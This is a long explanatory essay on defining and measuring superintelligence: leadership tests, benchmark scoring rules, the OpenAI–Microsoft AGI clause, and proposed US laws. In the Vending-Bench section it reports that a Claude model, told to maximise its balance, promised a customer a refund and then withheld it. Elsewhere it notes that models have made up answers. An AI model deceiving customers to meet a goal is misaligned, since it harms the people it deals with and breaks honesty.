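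If great intelligence reliably leads to good ends, that would be one of the most important discoveries about superintelligence. We couldn't make that discovery if the definition already included good ends, which is a strong reason to leave them out.

### Altman's leadership test

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has proposed a definition based almost entirely on decision-making. According to Windows Central's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims 'AGI' might have already "whooshed by"*, he offered "a candidate definition" on the Big Technology Podcast, under which a superintelligence does a better job as President of the United States, chief executive of a major company or head of a very large laboratory "than any person can even with the assistance of AI". Earlier, in September 2025, he had said that AI which makes scientific discoveries "that humans cannot make on their own" would start to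 feel like superintelligence (Fortune, 2025).

The "or" makes the test easier to pass than it sounds. On a literal reading, a system could pass by running laboratories better than anyone, even if it would be a disastrous president.

The last few words make it much harder. If the human leader can consult the same system, she can follow its advice every time and do exactly as well as it would alone. Suppose she overrules it in a fraction $r$ of decisions, and each time changes the value of the result by $d$ on average. If the system alone achieves $s$ per decision, the two together achieve

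$$s+rd$$

The system does better alone only if $d$ is negative, meaning her interventions do more harm than good. The test then measures whether the best human leader can still contribute anything. If she may only use a weaker AI, the test is easier for the system to pass. Altman didn't specify which AI he had in mind.

He also didn't specify how to separate a leader's ability from the authority of the office. A president's decisions take effect because officials, soldiers and courts treat them as valid. A machine with far better judgement but no office can only give advice, and the US Constitution reserves the presidency for natural-born citizens aged 35 or over. The test therefore has to be a hypothetical one about how well the system would do if people obeyed it as they obey a president.

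In Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence* (2025), Altman expected an AI eventually to run all of OpenAI much better than he does. The economist Tyler Cowen, who interviewed him, objected that a chief executive's public role is increasingly important. Altman answered that he could keep the public role and leave the AI "actually making the good decisions". He added that people trust other people far more than they trust an AI, even when this is irrational.

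An AI with better judgement than a human leader could still get worse results if people trust it less. Suppose that the AI's decisions would be worth 100 if everyone carried them out, and the human's only 70. If 90% of the staff cooperate with the human and half with the AI, the human achieves 63 and the AI 50. Some of the lost cooperation may be the AI's fault, if it explains its decisions badly. The rest is like a patient's preference for a human nurse, and shouldn't count in a definition of ability.

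Accountability is harder to set aside. Voters can remove a president, a board can dismiss a chief executive, and courts can punish both. Accountability isn't an ability, so a machine can't be better at it the way it can be better at planning. But many people would think a ruler nobody can remove is doing a bad job, however well the economy performs. Altman predicted at Davos in 2024 that humans would keep deciding what should happen in the world, and Fortune (2024) notes that he didn't base this on their having better judgement. If he is right, a system could have the abilities his later test requires and never get any of the three jobs.

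Finally, doing "a better job" as president depends on what a president should aim for. Wilks criticises an article for claiming that an "artificial President" would have to seek the greatest good of the greatest number. He argues that one could just as well program a political computer to follow strict rules, such as a rule against stealing. If two systems had equally good judgement, but only one would break a promise to an ally to save a thousand lives, voters would disagree about which was the better president, and measuring the systems' abilities wouldn't settle it. A company has the same problem to a lesser degree, because its shareholders roughly agree that they want it to make money.

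### Forecasts, shops and dilemmas

Nobody has let an AI system run a country, but researchers have tested smaller parts of good judgement.

Forecasting is the easiest part of wisdom and decision-making to score. The usual measure is the Brier score, which is the average of $(p-x)^2$ over many questions, where $p$ is the probability the forecaster gave an event and $x$ is 1 if it happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who always answers 50% gets 0.25. Forecasters need both knowledge and awareness of its limits to do well, because a confident mistake raises the score far more than a cautious one.

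ForecastBench, a benchmark from the Forecasting Research Institute, tests language models on events that haven't happened yet, so they can't have memorised the answers. It compares them with people, including superforecasters, who have outstanding records in earlier forecasting tournaments. In October 2025 the institute reported difficulty-adjusted scores of 0.081 for the superforecasters and 0.101 for the best model, GPT-4.5, where lower is better. That is roughly the difference between giving a 72% and a 68% chance to what actually happens. The models had already overtaken ordinary members of the public. The institute projected from the trend that they would match the superforecasters around the end of 2026, so the human lead may soon be gone, if it isn't already. However, a leader has to decide what to do about events as well as judge how likely they are.

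Business simulations include that step. In Vending-Bench, which the company Andon Labs released in early 2025, a model runs a simulated vending machine. It starts with $500, orders stock by email, sets prices and pays a daily fee. Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished with an average of about $2,200 over five runs. The one person who tried it finished with $844, but a single person is a very weak human baseline. The model was also erratic and sold nothing in its worst run.

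A real shop did worse than the simulated business. For about a month in 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs let Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. It sold metal cubes below cost and ignored an offer of $100 for drinks that cost $15. The value of the business fell from about $1,000 to less than $800. Customers at the real shop tried to talk the manager into discounts, which nobody had done in the simulation.

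Models have improved a great deal since then. In February 2026 Andon Labs reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had turned $500 into about $8,000 in a longer version of the simulation, a record at the time. The model had been told to do whatever it took to maximise its balance, and among other things it promised a customer a refund and then didn't pay it. Few people would call it wiser than its predecessors, although it showed better business judgement.

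Tests of wise reasoning are meant to score the thinking as well as the result. Psychologists give people a social dilemma, ask them to reflect on what should happen next, and have raters look for features such as humility and attention to other points of view. Johnson and colleagues propose giving AI systems new and more detailed versions of these dilemmas, including some that an AI might face, such as whether to carry out an ethically debatable request. Their paper doesn't report scores for any model, but it cites work from 2024 in which language models made up answers instead of admitting ignorance and misjudged the strength of their own evidence.

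The closest human comparison is probably a 2025 experiment by Danica Dillion and colleagues. Americans read advice on dilemmas from the *New York Times* column "The Ethicist" and from GPT-4o, and rated the model's advice as slightly more moral, trustworthy and thoughtful. This is a demanding comparison because the columnist is a philosophy professor. But the raters judged how wise the advice sounded, without learning what happened to anyone who followed it.

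### Why good decisions are hard to score

A shop owner can see a profit or loss within weeks, but the effects of a pension reform take decades to appear. By then other governments, wars and inventions have also affected the result, and nobody can observe what would have happened under a different decision.

Luck adds to the difficulty. A surgeon who recommends an operation with a 90% survival rate, when the alternative is certain death, has decided well even if the patient dies. Judging decision-makers by results therefore takes a large number of decisions. If one leader's decisions turn out well 60% of the time and another's 55%, one would need about 1,500 comparable decisions from each, more than any president makes about war, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level.

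Human raters could judge a superintelligence's reasoning instead, as in the wise-reasoning tests, but they may be no better at this than at judging its finished work. Johnson and colleagues ask how humans would know if an AI were wiser than they are, and leave the question open.

We would probably have to rely on a long record of smaller decisions that people can check. If a system's forecasts, investments and medical recommendations were consistently better than the experts', we would have some reason to trust it on pensions too. People choose human leaders this way, and they are often wrong. The inference is riskier for a machine, because uneven abilities make success at one kind of decision a weaker sign of success at another.

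Practical judgement is hard to test, but it still belongs in a broad definition because medicine, business and government consist largely of decisions under uncertainty. Bostrom's 2014 wording covers it without naming it. If a definition does name it, "sound judgement and well-calibrated confidence" would be better than "wisdom", because "wisdom" also implies something about the system's goals.

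## Must every ability be exceeded, by how much and compared with whom?

A system may be far better than humans at science but worse at dealing with people. Whether it is a superintelligence then depends on how many human abilities it must exceed, by how much, and whose abilities it is compared with. Morris and colleagues, Aguirre, and Genewein and colleagues set three quite different standards.

### From the best individual to a whole research field

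Morris and colleagues rank performance at five levels.

| Level | Performance on a task |
|---|---|
| Emerging | Equal to an unskilled human, or somewhat better |
| Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults |
| Expert | At least the 90th percentile |
| Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile |
| Superhuman | Better than every human |

*Levels of AGI* defines a system's general level as the one it reaches on most cognitive tasks, so a superintelligence outperforms everyone at most of them. The paper doesn't specify what share counts as "most", but says it is likely to be very high and probably below 100%, because a system with a few gaps would still have a large impact, and people have gaps too. It also leaves open whether some tasks, such as learning new skills, should be compulsory. It suggests that the labour-replacement standard in OpenAI's Charter best fits its "Exceptional"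 level, one step below superintelligence.

Beating everyone at a skill is harder when more people have it. If ability follows a bell curve, the best of a thousand practitioners is typically about 3.2 standard deviations above the average, and the best of ten million about 5.3. So a machine could probably become "superhuman" at translating Old Norse sooner than at writing English. The levels also don't distinguish a system that barely beats the world champion from one that no human could come close to beating.

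Keep the Future Human divides general-purpose AI into four tiers. "Human-competitive" systems work at the level of an average person, and "expert-competitive" systems do most tasks as well as an expert but with limited autonomy. "Full" AGI does roughly all intellectual tasks at expert level or above, which no human can do. Aguirre asks readers to imagine the ten most competent people they know of combined into one person who also speaks 100 languages and never gets tired.

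Superintelligence is the fourth tier. Aguirre pictures it, at minimum, as a large number of AGIs that are each much more capable than the top human expert, coordinate very well and run at 100 times human speed. It must far surpass people in all domains and outperform their collective expertise, but its lead may be in generality, quality, speed "and/or other measures". Read literally, the "or" means that a system could qualify by doing work no better than a good research institute's, if it finished a hundred times sooner. Bostrom's speed and collective forms of superintelligence would qualify in the same way, but a system that falls short in even one domain would not.

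Genewein and colleagues set the most detailed standard. Their ASI must reliably beat groups of tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on one problem for ten years with 2010 technology. It must do so on virtually all tasks of human activity, in a tenth of the time or less. With 20,000 experts, the ASI would have to beat 200,000 person-years of work within one year. Such a group is about as large as a specialised research field or a big corporation. The ASI may consist of millions of copies working in parallel.

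Comparing a system with a group is a clever way to require a large lead, because one only has to specify how many scientists the system must beat, not define "twice as good as the best scientist". But extra people help with some tasks much more than with others. Genewein and colleagues count the group's best possible result, whether it comes from teamwork or from its best member. If the task is to comfort a widow, twenty thousand experts would do best to send one person, and the system would only have to beat that person by any margin. The system therefore needs an enormous lead over individuals in vaccine design, but perhaps only a tiny one in comforting people.

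Nobody can run this contest. The nearest substitute is to look at the historical record. If a system solves in months a problem that a field has worked on for ten years without success, that is some evidence that the system outperforms the field. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because real fields are badly coordinated and many open problems have only ever had a handful of people working on them. For example, a system that proves an old conjecture may have outperformed only five mathematicians who each worked on it now and then.

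Genewein and colleagues also consider a "human obsolescence" definition, under which a system is an ASI if it performs virtually the same alone as with a large group of humans. Suppose the human group scores 100 alone, the system scores 150 alone, and the two score 190 together. The system beats the group, but people still add 40 points, so the system doesn't meet this definition.

They give two reasons for setting this definition aside. First, it sets a higher bar, possibly much higher, because people working with a powerful AI might keep contributing long after the AI had surpassed them. Second, it could mislead readers into thinking that people would no longer be needed. Even if humans could contribute no further cognitive work, they would still be needed to use the system in ways that produce things people find worthwhile.

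That second reason seems to be more about the name than the criterion. The criterion resembles the version of Altman's leadership test in which the human leader may consult the same system. The criterion has the advantage of letting the humans use every available tool, so it needs no cut-off date like 2010.

### The Legg–Hutter measure

Genewein and colleagues can be relaxed about where exactly the line falls because they think of intelligence as a continuum. They base this on the measure from *Universal Intelligence*:

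$$\Upsilon(\pi)=\sum_{\mu}2^{-K(\mu)}\,V^{\pi}_{\mu}$$

As before, $\Upsilon(\pi)$ is the score of the agent $\pi$, and $\mu$ runs over every environment that a computer could simulate. $V^{\pi}_{\mu}$ is the agent's expected reward in $\mu$, on a scale from 0 to 1. $K(\mu)$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates $\mu$, so each extra bit halves the weight $2^{-K(\mu)}$.

An environment with a 10-bit program has a weight of 1 in 1,024, and one with a 20-bit program has a weight of about 1 in a million. The weights add up to at most 1, so the score also lies between 0 and 1. AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter devised, by definition gets the highest possible score.

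The formula specifies the tasks and how to combine the scores on them, but it doesn't refer to people, so it sets no threshold for superintelligence. To set one, we would have to choose between a median human, a top expert and a research field as the comparison, work out its score, and decide how far above that score a system must be.

Its weights also have strange results. A program that simulates a hospital ward, with its patients and their diseases, might need a million bits. Its weight would then be $2^{-1{,}000{,}000}$, so an agent could be very bad at nursing and its score would hardly change. One could restrict the sum to tasks that interest humans, but someone would have to choose them, and Genewein and colleagues warn that a strict limit would invalidate many of the proofs that AIXI is optimal. The weights also depend on the programming language. Switching languages changes each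 $K(\mu)$ by no more than a fixed number of bits, but that number can be large enough to change which of two agents scores higher.

Legg and Hutter justify the weights by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports their idea of measuring intelligence by decisions in many environments but rejects this justification. The paper is about decisions with missing data, where the simplest assumption can be wrong. Suppose a third of the patients drop out of a drug trial. The simplest assumption is that they did as well as the others, but they may have left because the drug made them ill. A sensible doctor would want a treatment that works tolerably well in both cases, however much more complex the second explanation is.

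The score is also impossible to compute. Proving that a program is the shortest one that simulates an environment requires ruling out every shorter program. Some of those keep running without producing anything, and no general method can tell which of them will eventually finish. One can run all the short programs for longer and longer, and lower the estimate of $K(\mu)$ whenever a shorter one is found to simulate the environment. The estimate will eventually reach the true value, but nobody can tell when it has. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, therefore call the measure "only asymptotically computable" and concede that building a practical test from it is not straightforward.

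### One profile, several verdicts

Practical tests produce a short list of scores. Take an invented system and ten abilities, each on a scale where the best human scores 100. The system scores 200 in eight of them, including mathematics, science and planning, and 60 in social skill and wisdom. Its average is

$$\frac{8\times 200+2\times 60}{10}=172$$

| Rule for superintelligence | Result | Verdict |
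|---|---|---|
| The average is above 100 | 172 | Yes |
| More than half of the scores are above 100 | 80% | Yes |
| At least 90% of the scores are above 100 | 80% | No |
| The lowest score is above 100 | 60 | No |

The system does not meet Bostrom's 1998 definition, which names social skills and general wisdom, or Aguirre's, which covers all domains. Whether it qualifies under the scheme of Morris and colleagues depends on whether 80% is a "very high percentage".

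*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) objects to averages because they let strengths make up for weaknesses. Other kinds of average allow less of this. For scores $x_1,\dots,x_n$, a generalised mean is

$$M_p=\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_i x_i^{\,p}\right)^{1/p}$$

At $p=1$ this is the ordinary average. At $p=-1$ it is the harmonic mean that Imas and colleagues use for firms, and as $p$ falls further it approaches the lowest score. The invented system still scores 136 at $p=-1$, and it drops below 100 only when $p$ is less than about −2.9, which is a severe penalty for weakness.

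Another approach sets a minimum for each ability. *The Geometry of Benchmarks* (2025) sorts tests into families such as reasoning, memory and social interaction, takes a system's worst result in each family, and requires that result to reach the family's threshold. The thresholds can differ, so someone who thinks a superintelligence must be brilliant at science but only tolerable with people could require 150 in science and 50 in social skill. The invented system would then pass.

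Unlike the other rules in the table, averaging only makes sense if a point means the same in every ability. In chess, for example, the best engine's rating of 3643 is 126% of Magnus Carlsen's 2882, so its score would be 126. But only differences between Elo ratings predict results, so adding 10,000 points to every player's rating would leave every prediction the same while lowering the engine's score to 106. If the invented system's eight scores of 200 were 110 on some equally good scale, its average would be exactly 100, and it would no longer exceed the best humans. The share above 100 and the lowest score would give the same verdicts as before.

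A rule based on the share of abilities exceeded depends on how finely one divides the abilities. Suppose we split social skill into persuasion, negotiation, cooperation, comforting people and teaching, and the system is below 100 in all five. It now exceeds the best humans in eight abilities out of fourteen, or 57%, although the system itself has not changed.

Another weakness of the lowest-score rule is that the more abilities one tests, the more likely it is that some test gives a wrong result. Suppose a system exceeds the best human at everything, but each test has an independent 5% chance of missing this. The system would pass all of ten tests with a probability of $0.95^{10}$, or about 60%, and all of a hundred tests with a probability of about 0.6%. This is a good reason to follow Morris and colleagues in asking for slightly less than 100%, at least in a test, even if the definition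 says "every".

Whether a system counts as superintelligent can depend as much on whom it is compared with as on which rule is used. If the median person scores 50 in each ability, the invented system exceeds the median in all ten and is superintelligent under every rule. If a large team of experts scores 250 in the eight abilities where the system scores 200, the system exceeds the team in none of the ten.

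Even "better than every human" is ambiguous, because the best humans at ten abilities are probably ten different people. The wisest person alive might score 100 in wisdom and 50 in everything else. The invented system has a higher average and beats her at the other nine abilities, but she is still wiser. The system qualifies if the phrase means that no individual is better overall, but not if it means that nobody is better at any one ability.

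Todd's *Do we already have AGI?* gives a reason to care about the low scores. AI with narrower abilities than ours remains a tool that makes people more productive, whereas a system that can do almost everything a person can might act as an independent agent. His argument is about AGI, but it also applies to superintelligence. A system that designs excellent hospitals but can't tell when the nurses are about to strike needs a human manager, however high its average score.

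### What *A Definition of AGI* measures

Hendrycks and colleagues make the most detailed attempt to turn a profile of abilities into a single number. Each of their ten abilities contributes up to 10% to an "AGI score". They specify that 100% stands for a well-educated adult who is highly proficient in all ten, not for the combined skills of all educated people.

A system can't earn more than 10% for any ability, however good it is. This has a large effect on the aggregation rule. If we cap the invented system's scores at 100 in the same way, its average falls from 172 to

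$$\frac{8\times 100+2\times 60}{10}=92$$

With the cap, the average can reach 100 only if every ability does. A score of 100 therefore means the same as it would under the lowest-score rule, while lower scores still show progress. But the cap also makes the score useless for identifying superintelligence as it stands, because a system that matches a well-educated adult at everything would get 100%, the same as one that outthinks the whole of humanity.

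Hendrycks and colleagues give emotional abilities no heading of their own. They count understanding other people's feelings under common sense, recognising emotions in faces under image captioning, and working out what other people believe under reasoning. Common sense and working out beliefs are worth 2% each. GPT-5 got full marks for both, but the sample question about beliefs is quite easy: would a shopper who picks up a closed can of crisps know that the crisps inside are mouldy? None of these items covers managing emotions.

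Creativity also has no heading. The closest ability is fluency, worth 6%, with tasks such as listing as many uses for a pencil as possible or thinking of ways to get a reluctant child to school. These tasks test divergent thinking but don't show whether any of the ideas is valuable. Wisdom is missing too, though planning is worth 1% and avoiding made-up facts 4%. A system could therefore do badly at most of what earlier definitions meant by social skill, creativity and wisdom and still score above 80%.

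The published scores are now mainly of historical interest. GPT-4, from 2023, got 27%, with zeros for reasoning, long-term memory storage, vision and hearing. GPT-5, from 2025, got 57%. It gained seven points in reasoning and six each in mathematics and hearing, but none in memory storage, memory retrieval or speed. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that the total can mislead, because a system with 90% overall and no memory storage would have a kind of amnesia. They recommend publishing the score for each ability.

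"A Definition of AGI" describes how a strength can hide a weakness. A model that can't form lasting memories can reread a huge amount of text each time it answers, which looks like remembering. But this takes a lot of computation, and it fails when a task needs days or weeks of accumulated context. Whether such a workaround should count depends on the definition. If only results matter, it counts whenever the system gives the right answer.

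The project's website still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5 in August 2026, so claims about newer models are based on other evidence. After OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, said of AGI, "I do think we're there", and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that AGI had arrived. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes that neither specified a definition, test or threshold.

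Astra's best-known result is on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark in which a system must explore unfamiliar puzzle worlds and work out the goal without instructions. It scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard software and 99.9% with software that preserves the model's reasoning between requests. According to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*, Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. This is strong evidence of how well Astra learns in closed puzzles with fixed rules. But it is only one entry in a jagged profile of abilities, and it doesn't show whether the model can store a memory for a month or calm an angry customer.

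### The objection that intelligence has no single scale

Aguirre holds that intelligence has many dimensions and that there is no single "human level". One might conclude that "more intelligent than humans" has no definite meaning, and that the idea of superintelligence is as confused as the idea that one city is "more" than another.

People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists use a statistical factor called $g$, for general intelligence, to capture what the results have in common. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) calls it surprising that researchers have argued about general intelligence in machines largely without reference to this work. The abilities of AI models may also rise together. Hendrycks and colleagues cite two studies from 2024 in which a variety of abilities rose closely with the amount of computing used to train the model.

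But a model's abilities can be uneven even when they share a common factor. Suppose that three models score 60, 80 and 100 in mathematics and 5, 10 and 15 in memory, again with the best human at 100. The two abilities are perfectly correlated, so a single number is enough to rank the models. Yet all three have very poor memories, and we can't use that number to decide whether the best model exceeds people overall unless we know how far skill in mathematics makes up for a poor memory.

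The Legg–Hutter measure answers such questions by assigning weights, but the critic can ask why anyone should accept those weights. The same is true of the equal weights in *A Definition of AGI*, which Hendrycks and colleagues describe as one of many reasonable choices. For the invented system, let $w$ be the combined weight of social skill and wisdom. Its weighted average is below 100 if

$$200(1-w)+60w<100,\quad\text{that is,}\quad w>\tfrac{5}{7}\approx 71\%$$

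Few people would weight two of ten abilities that heavily in a general definition, but a hospice might when hiring a carer.

The objection doesn't affect a system that exceeds the best humans in every ability. If all its scores are above 100, so is their average, whatever the weights and however the individual scales are stretched or squeezed. One can say that such a system exceeds people without believing in a single quantity called intelligence, just as one can say that a flat is better than another if it is larger, cheaper, quieter and closer to work. Fods12's complaint that Bostrom treats intelligence as one measurable thing is therefore a problem for Bostrom's growth equation, but not necessarily for his definition.

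A more radical version of the objection is that researchers don't agree on what to measure. Aguilera Briones compares the levels of Morris and colleagues, the ten abilities of Hendrycks and colleagues, and the AI researcher François Chollet's definition of intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. He argues that these are three different quantities, not three estimates of the same one. For example, a system might lead in all ten abilities after training on most of the internet and still need a thousand times as many examples as a child to learn a new game.

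A strict definition can account for much of this by adding efficient learning to the list of abilities. But each addition makes the definition harder to satisfy and leaves more systems that are neither above nor below humans. "Better at some things and worse at others" describes those systems well, but is of little use to a forecaster or a court.

A strict rule can also require a large lead without a common scale, if it sets the margin for each ability in that ability's own units. A system might have to lead by 400 rating points in chess and make half as many wrong diagnoses as the best doctor. This avoids having to decide how large a lead in chess would make up for a missed cancer. Somebody would still have to choose the margins, though, and it is hard to see what unit would measure how well a system comforts people.

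## What happens when the definition enters contracts and law?

An ambiguous definition does more harm in a contract or a law than in a philosophy book, because meeting the definition can end a payment or trigger a fine. Somebody has to decide whether a particular system meets it. The best-documented attempt to decide this concerns AGI rather than superintelligence, but a great deal of money depended on the answer.

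### OpenAI and Microsoft

When Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in 2019, OpenAI said it would raise money by licensing some of its "pre-AGI technologies". Their contract became public years later as an exhibit in the Musk v. Altman trial. TechYes' *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026) reports that the contract defines AGI in almost the same words as OpenAI's Charter. VentureBeat reported that the six members of OpenAI's nonprofit board would decide when the company had attained AGI. Once they did, Microsoft's licences would not cover the new system.

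This gave OpenAI control of the trigger, and Microsoft reportedly worried that OpenAI might declare AGI too early (Fortune, 2025). Such a declaration would have been hard to disprove, because honest people can disagree for years about what counts as "most" work.

A later agreement, from 2023, reportedly added a financial threshold. According to the report, as summarised in The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns*, AI systems would have to outperform humans at most commercially valuable work and also earn about $100 billion for OpenAI's early investors. That sum was the most those investors were entitled to receive and was not based on any theory of intelligence.

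*Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) quotes a different version, in which the systems only need "the ability to generate" the profits. An accountant can check whether a system has earned $100 billion, but judging whether it *could* earn that much requires forecasting its customers, prices and competitors. A system might also lose the ability when a rival releases a cheaper system.

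In October 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft agreed that an independent expert panel would now have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI (OpenAI, 2025). OpenAI would pay Microsoft a share of its revenue until the panel did so. Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until the verification or 2030, whichever came first. Its rights to models and products would last through 2032, whether or not the panel had verified AGI.

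The announcement didn't name the panel's members or the test they would use. Siegler, a technology commentator, asked how a panel could define AGI when the companies couldn't. Even if the panel only had to apply the definition in the contract, the word "most" doesn't specify a measure, so its members could disagree about whether AGI had been reached because one counted occupations and another counted wages.

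Neither Microsoft nor OpenAI seemed to expect AGI to arrive at a single moment. The Decoder notes that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had dismissed self-declared AGI milestones as "nonsensical benchmark hacking". OpenAI wrote in March 2025 that it saw the first AGI as "just one point along a series of systems of increasing usefulness".

Under the October terms, if Microsoft used OpenAI's technology to develop AGI before anyone had declared it, its models would be subject to limits on computing power. Because this restriction applies before a panel has recognised AGI, it can't depend on the panel's decision, and computing power is easier to measure.

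The companies changed the terms again in April 2026. OpenAI (2026) announced that its payments to Microsoft would continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a total cap, and that Microsoft's licence would run through 2032 but no longer be exclusive. The announcement sets calendar dates for both and doesn't mention AGI. Willison and the analysts at Directions on Microsoft (2026) conclude that the AGI clause no longer applies. They infer this from the announcement rather than the contract, but the inference is safe because payments that continue regardless of progress can't stop because of AGI.

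### A call for a ban and a bill

A ban on superintelligence has to specify which systems it covers, so a date alone isn't enough. In October 2025, the non-profit Future of Life Institute published its *Statement on Superintelligence*, which more than 70,000 people have signed. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supports building it.

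An introductory note describes superintelligence as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". The note doesn't list specific abilities, so decision-making, creativity and social skill count only because they are cognitive. "All humans" could mean each person separately, in which case a machine would have to beat the best negotiator at negotiating. It could also mean everyone together, which would be an even higher bar than Google DeepMind's comparison with tens of thousands of experts.

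This wording is precise enough for a petition but not for a law. A regulator would have to know which scientists count towards a consensus, and whether public support must be shown by a referendum, an opinion poll or a vote in parliament. Under the Statement, though, the ban stays in force if nobody can agree.

Researchers have also drafted an international agreement along these lines. It would postpone superintelligence, potentially for decades, until people have developed and adopted measures to make it safe.

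On 29 September 2025, US senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, a bill that defines artificial superintelligence. According to a summary by the legislative tracker CongressDocket, the definition includes long-term autonomous operation and superhuman cognitive performance.

The bill's autonomy condition goes beyond the Statement. A system that answered every question better than any expert, but stopped after each answer, could meet the Statement's definition but probably not the bill's. Autonomy also requires decision-making, because a system that runs a factory for a year has to choose what to do thousands of times without asking anyone.

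However, the bill's testing programme would also cover AI systems that fall short of superintelligence. The Department of Energy would have to set it up within 90 days for "advanced" AI systems, which the bill defines as those trained with more than $10^{26}$ computing operations. Companies that didn't comply would face fines of at least $1 million a day, according to LegisLetter's *S. 2938*. BillTrack50 lists the "risks of approaching artificial superintelligence" among the programme's subjects, and says the programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

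A developer can calculate in advance whether a training run will cross this threshold. A common rule of thumb for language models is

$$C\approx 6ND$$

where $C$ is the number of operations, $N$ is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the model) and $D$ is the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the training text. A model with a trillion parameters and 17 trillion tokens needs about $1.02\times10^{26}$ operations, just over the line.

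But this definition measures how much computation went into a system, not what the system can do. Genewein and colleagues estimate that algorithms become about three times as efficient each year. At that rate, a developer could train an equally capable model three years later with a twenty-seventh of the computation, or about $3.7\times10^{24}$ operations, and the programme would not cover it. The Secretary of Energy could propose a new definition, but it would take effect only after a joint resolution of Congress approving it became law. Officials revised the old export threshold for computers six times within a decade, and Congress would struggle to keep up that pace.

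By mid-2026 neither chamber had passed the bill. LegisLetter and BillTrack50 list its latest action as referral to the Senate Commerce Committee on the day it was introduced. The Lobby News instead lists hearings in the Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee, and it's unclear which account is right. If the bill doesn't become law before this Congress ends in January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

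### Executive Order 14434

Exactly a year after the senators introduced their bill, President Trump signed Executive Order 14434, "Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence", which uses nearly the same word for something else. It directs federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" or "AI". Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*, reports that Trump had told the UN General Assembly that "artificial" made the technology sound fake. He then held a poll on his social network, in which "super intelligence" beat "superior intelligence" with 65% of more than 50,000 votes.

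For now, "Super Intelligence" means whatever US law already calls artificial intelligence. *15 U.S.C. § 9401* defines this as a machine-based system that can, for objectives set by humans, make "predictions, recommendations or decisions influencing real or virtual environments". The decisions don't have to be good, so a spam filter, which decides which emails to hide, counts as a super intelligence under the order.

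| | Tasks | Compared with | Required lead | Legal effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement on Superintelligence | Essentially all cognitive tasks | All humans | Significant | None; it calls for a ban |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Cognitive performance, with long-term autonomy | Humans | "Superhuman", in CongressDocket's summary | None yet; testing would depend on computing power |
| Executive Order 14434 | Predictions, recommendations or decisions | Nobody | None | Changes the wording that federal agencies use |

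The order has little immediate effect outside the government. It changes no statute, puts no obligations on private parties and contains no penalties, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *What's In A Name?* (2026). Existing regulations, contracts and grants can keep their wording.

The order's request for a new legal definition could matter later. The order gave Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, 60 days to send the president draft legislation, including advice on whether the new definition should modify, expand or replace the existing definition of artificial intelligence. That period ended on 28 November 2026. There seems to be no public report that Kratsios delivered the draft, but he may have done so privately, since Arnold & Porter note that the order doesn't specify whether the draft will be public.

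Only Congress can adopt the new definition, and the consequences depend on whether it modifies the old one or replaces it. If Congress replaced the definition of artificial intelligence with a demanding definition of superintelligence, laws that rely on the old definition might stop applying to ordinary AI systems, and perhaps to every system that exists. If Congress only changed the name, those laws would work as before, but the United States could end up with "super intelligence" as the term for any AI and, if the Hawley–Blumenthal bill passed, "artificial superintelligence" as the term for the superhuman kind. Judges and everyone who signs a contract would then have to distinguish between the two terms.

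The president has claimed that the new term will spread to companies. On the day the 60 days ran out, he complained that a Fox News host kept saying "artificial". In a post quoted in Hindustan Times' *‘Accuracy in language’*, he promised that the chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial regulator, "will soon be making that term mandatory".

The SEC had not confirmed this. The Straits Times' *Trump says US regulator plans to mandate use of ‘super intelligence’ term* (2026), a Bloomberg report, says neither the White House nor the SEC immediately gave details. The SEC could issue guidance or question companies about the wording of their filings. A binding requirement would probably need formal rulemaking with a cost-benefit analysis, and companies might challenge it as compelled speech under the First Amendment. Such a rule would also fit badly with the purpose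 of disclosure, because a company that followed it by describing its spam filter as "super intelligence" would mislead some investors.

### Recognising the threshold in time

If Microsoft and OpenAI's panel had verified AGI six months late, OpenAI would have paid Microsoft for six months too long, and a court could have ordered a refund. A court can't correct a late finding under a safety law this way, because by the time a regulator has established that a system is superintelligent, the owner may have used it for months or given copies to others.

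A ban on *developing* superintelligence is meant to prevent this, but it requires developers to know what a system will be able to do before they finish building it. They can estimate some abilities from smaller models, but these estimates are sometimes wrong.

The usual remedy is to act well below the limit. Suppose that a law forbids any system with a score above $T$, that scores double every $d$ months, and that $L$ months can pass between a system reaching a score and the regulator acting on it. To act before a system passes $T$, the regulator needs a trigger no higher than

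$$\frac{T}{2^{L/d}}$$

With $d=4$, tests every six months and two more months for the results, $L$ is 8 and the trigger has to be a quarter of the limit. A trigger that low would also stop many systems that would never have passed the limit. The calculation also needs a score, which "significantly outperforms all humans" doesn't provide, and no court could assemble the thousands of experts that DeepMind's version would need.

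### Proving an ability that nobody can certify

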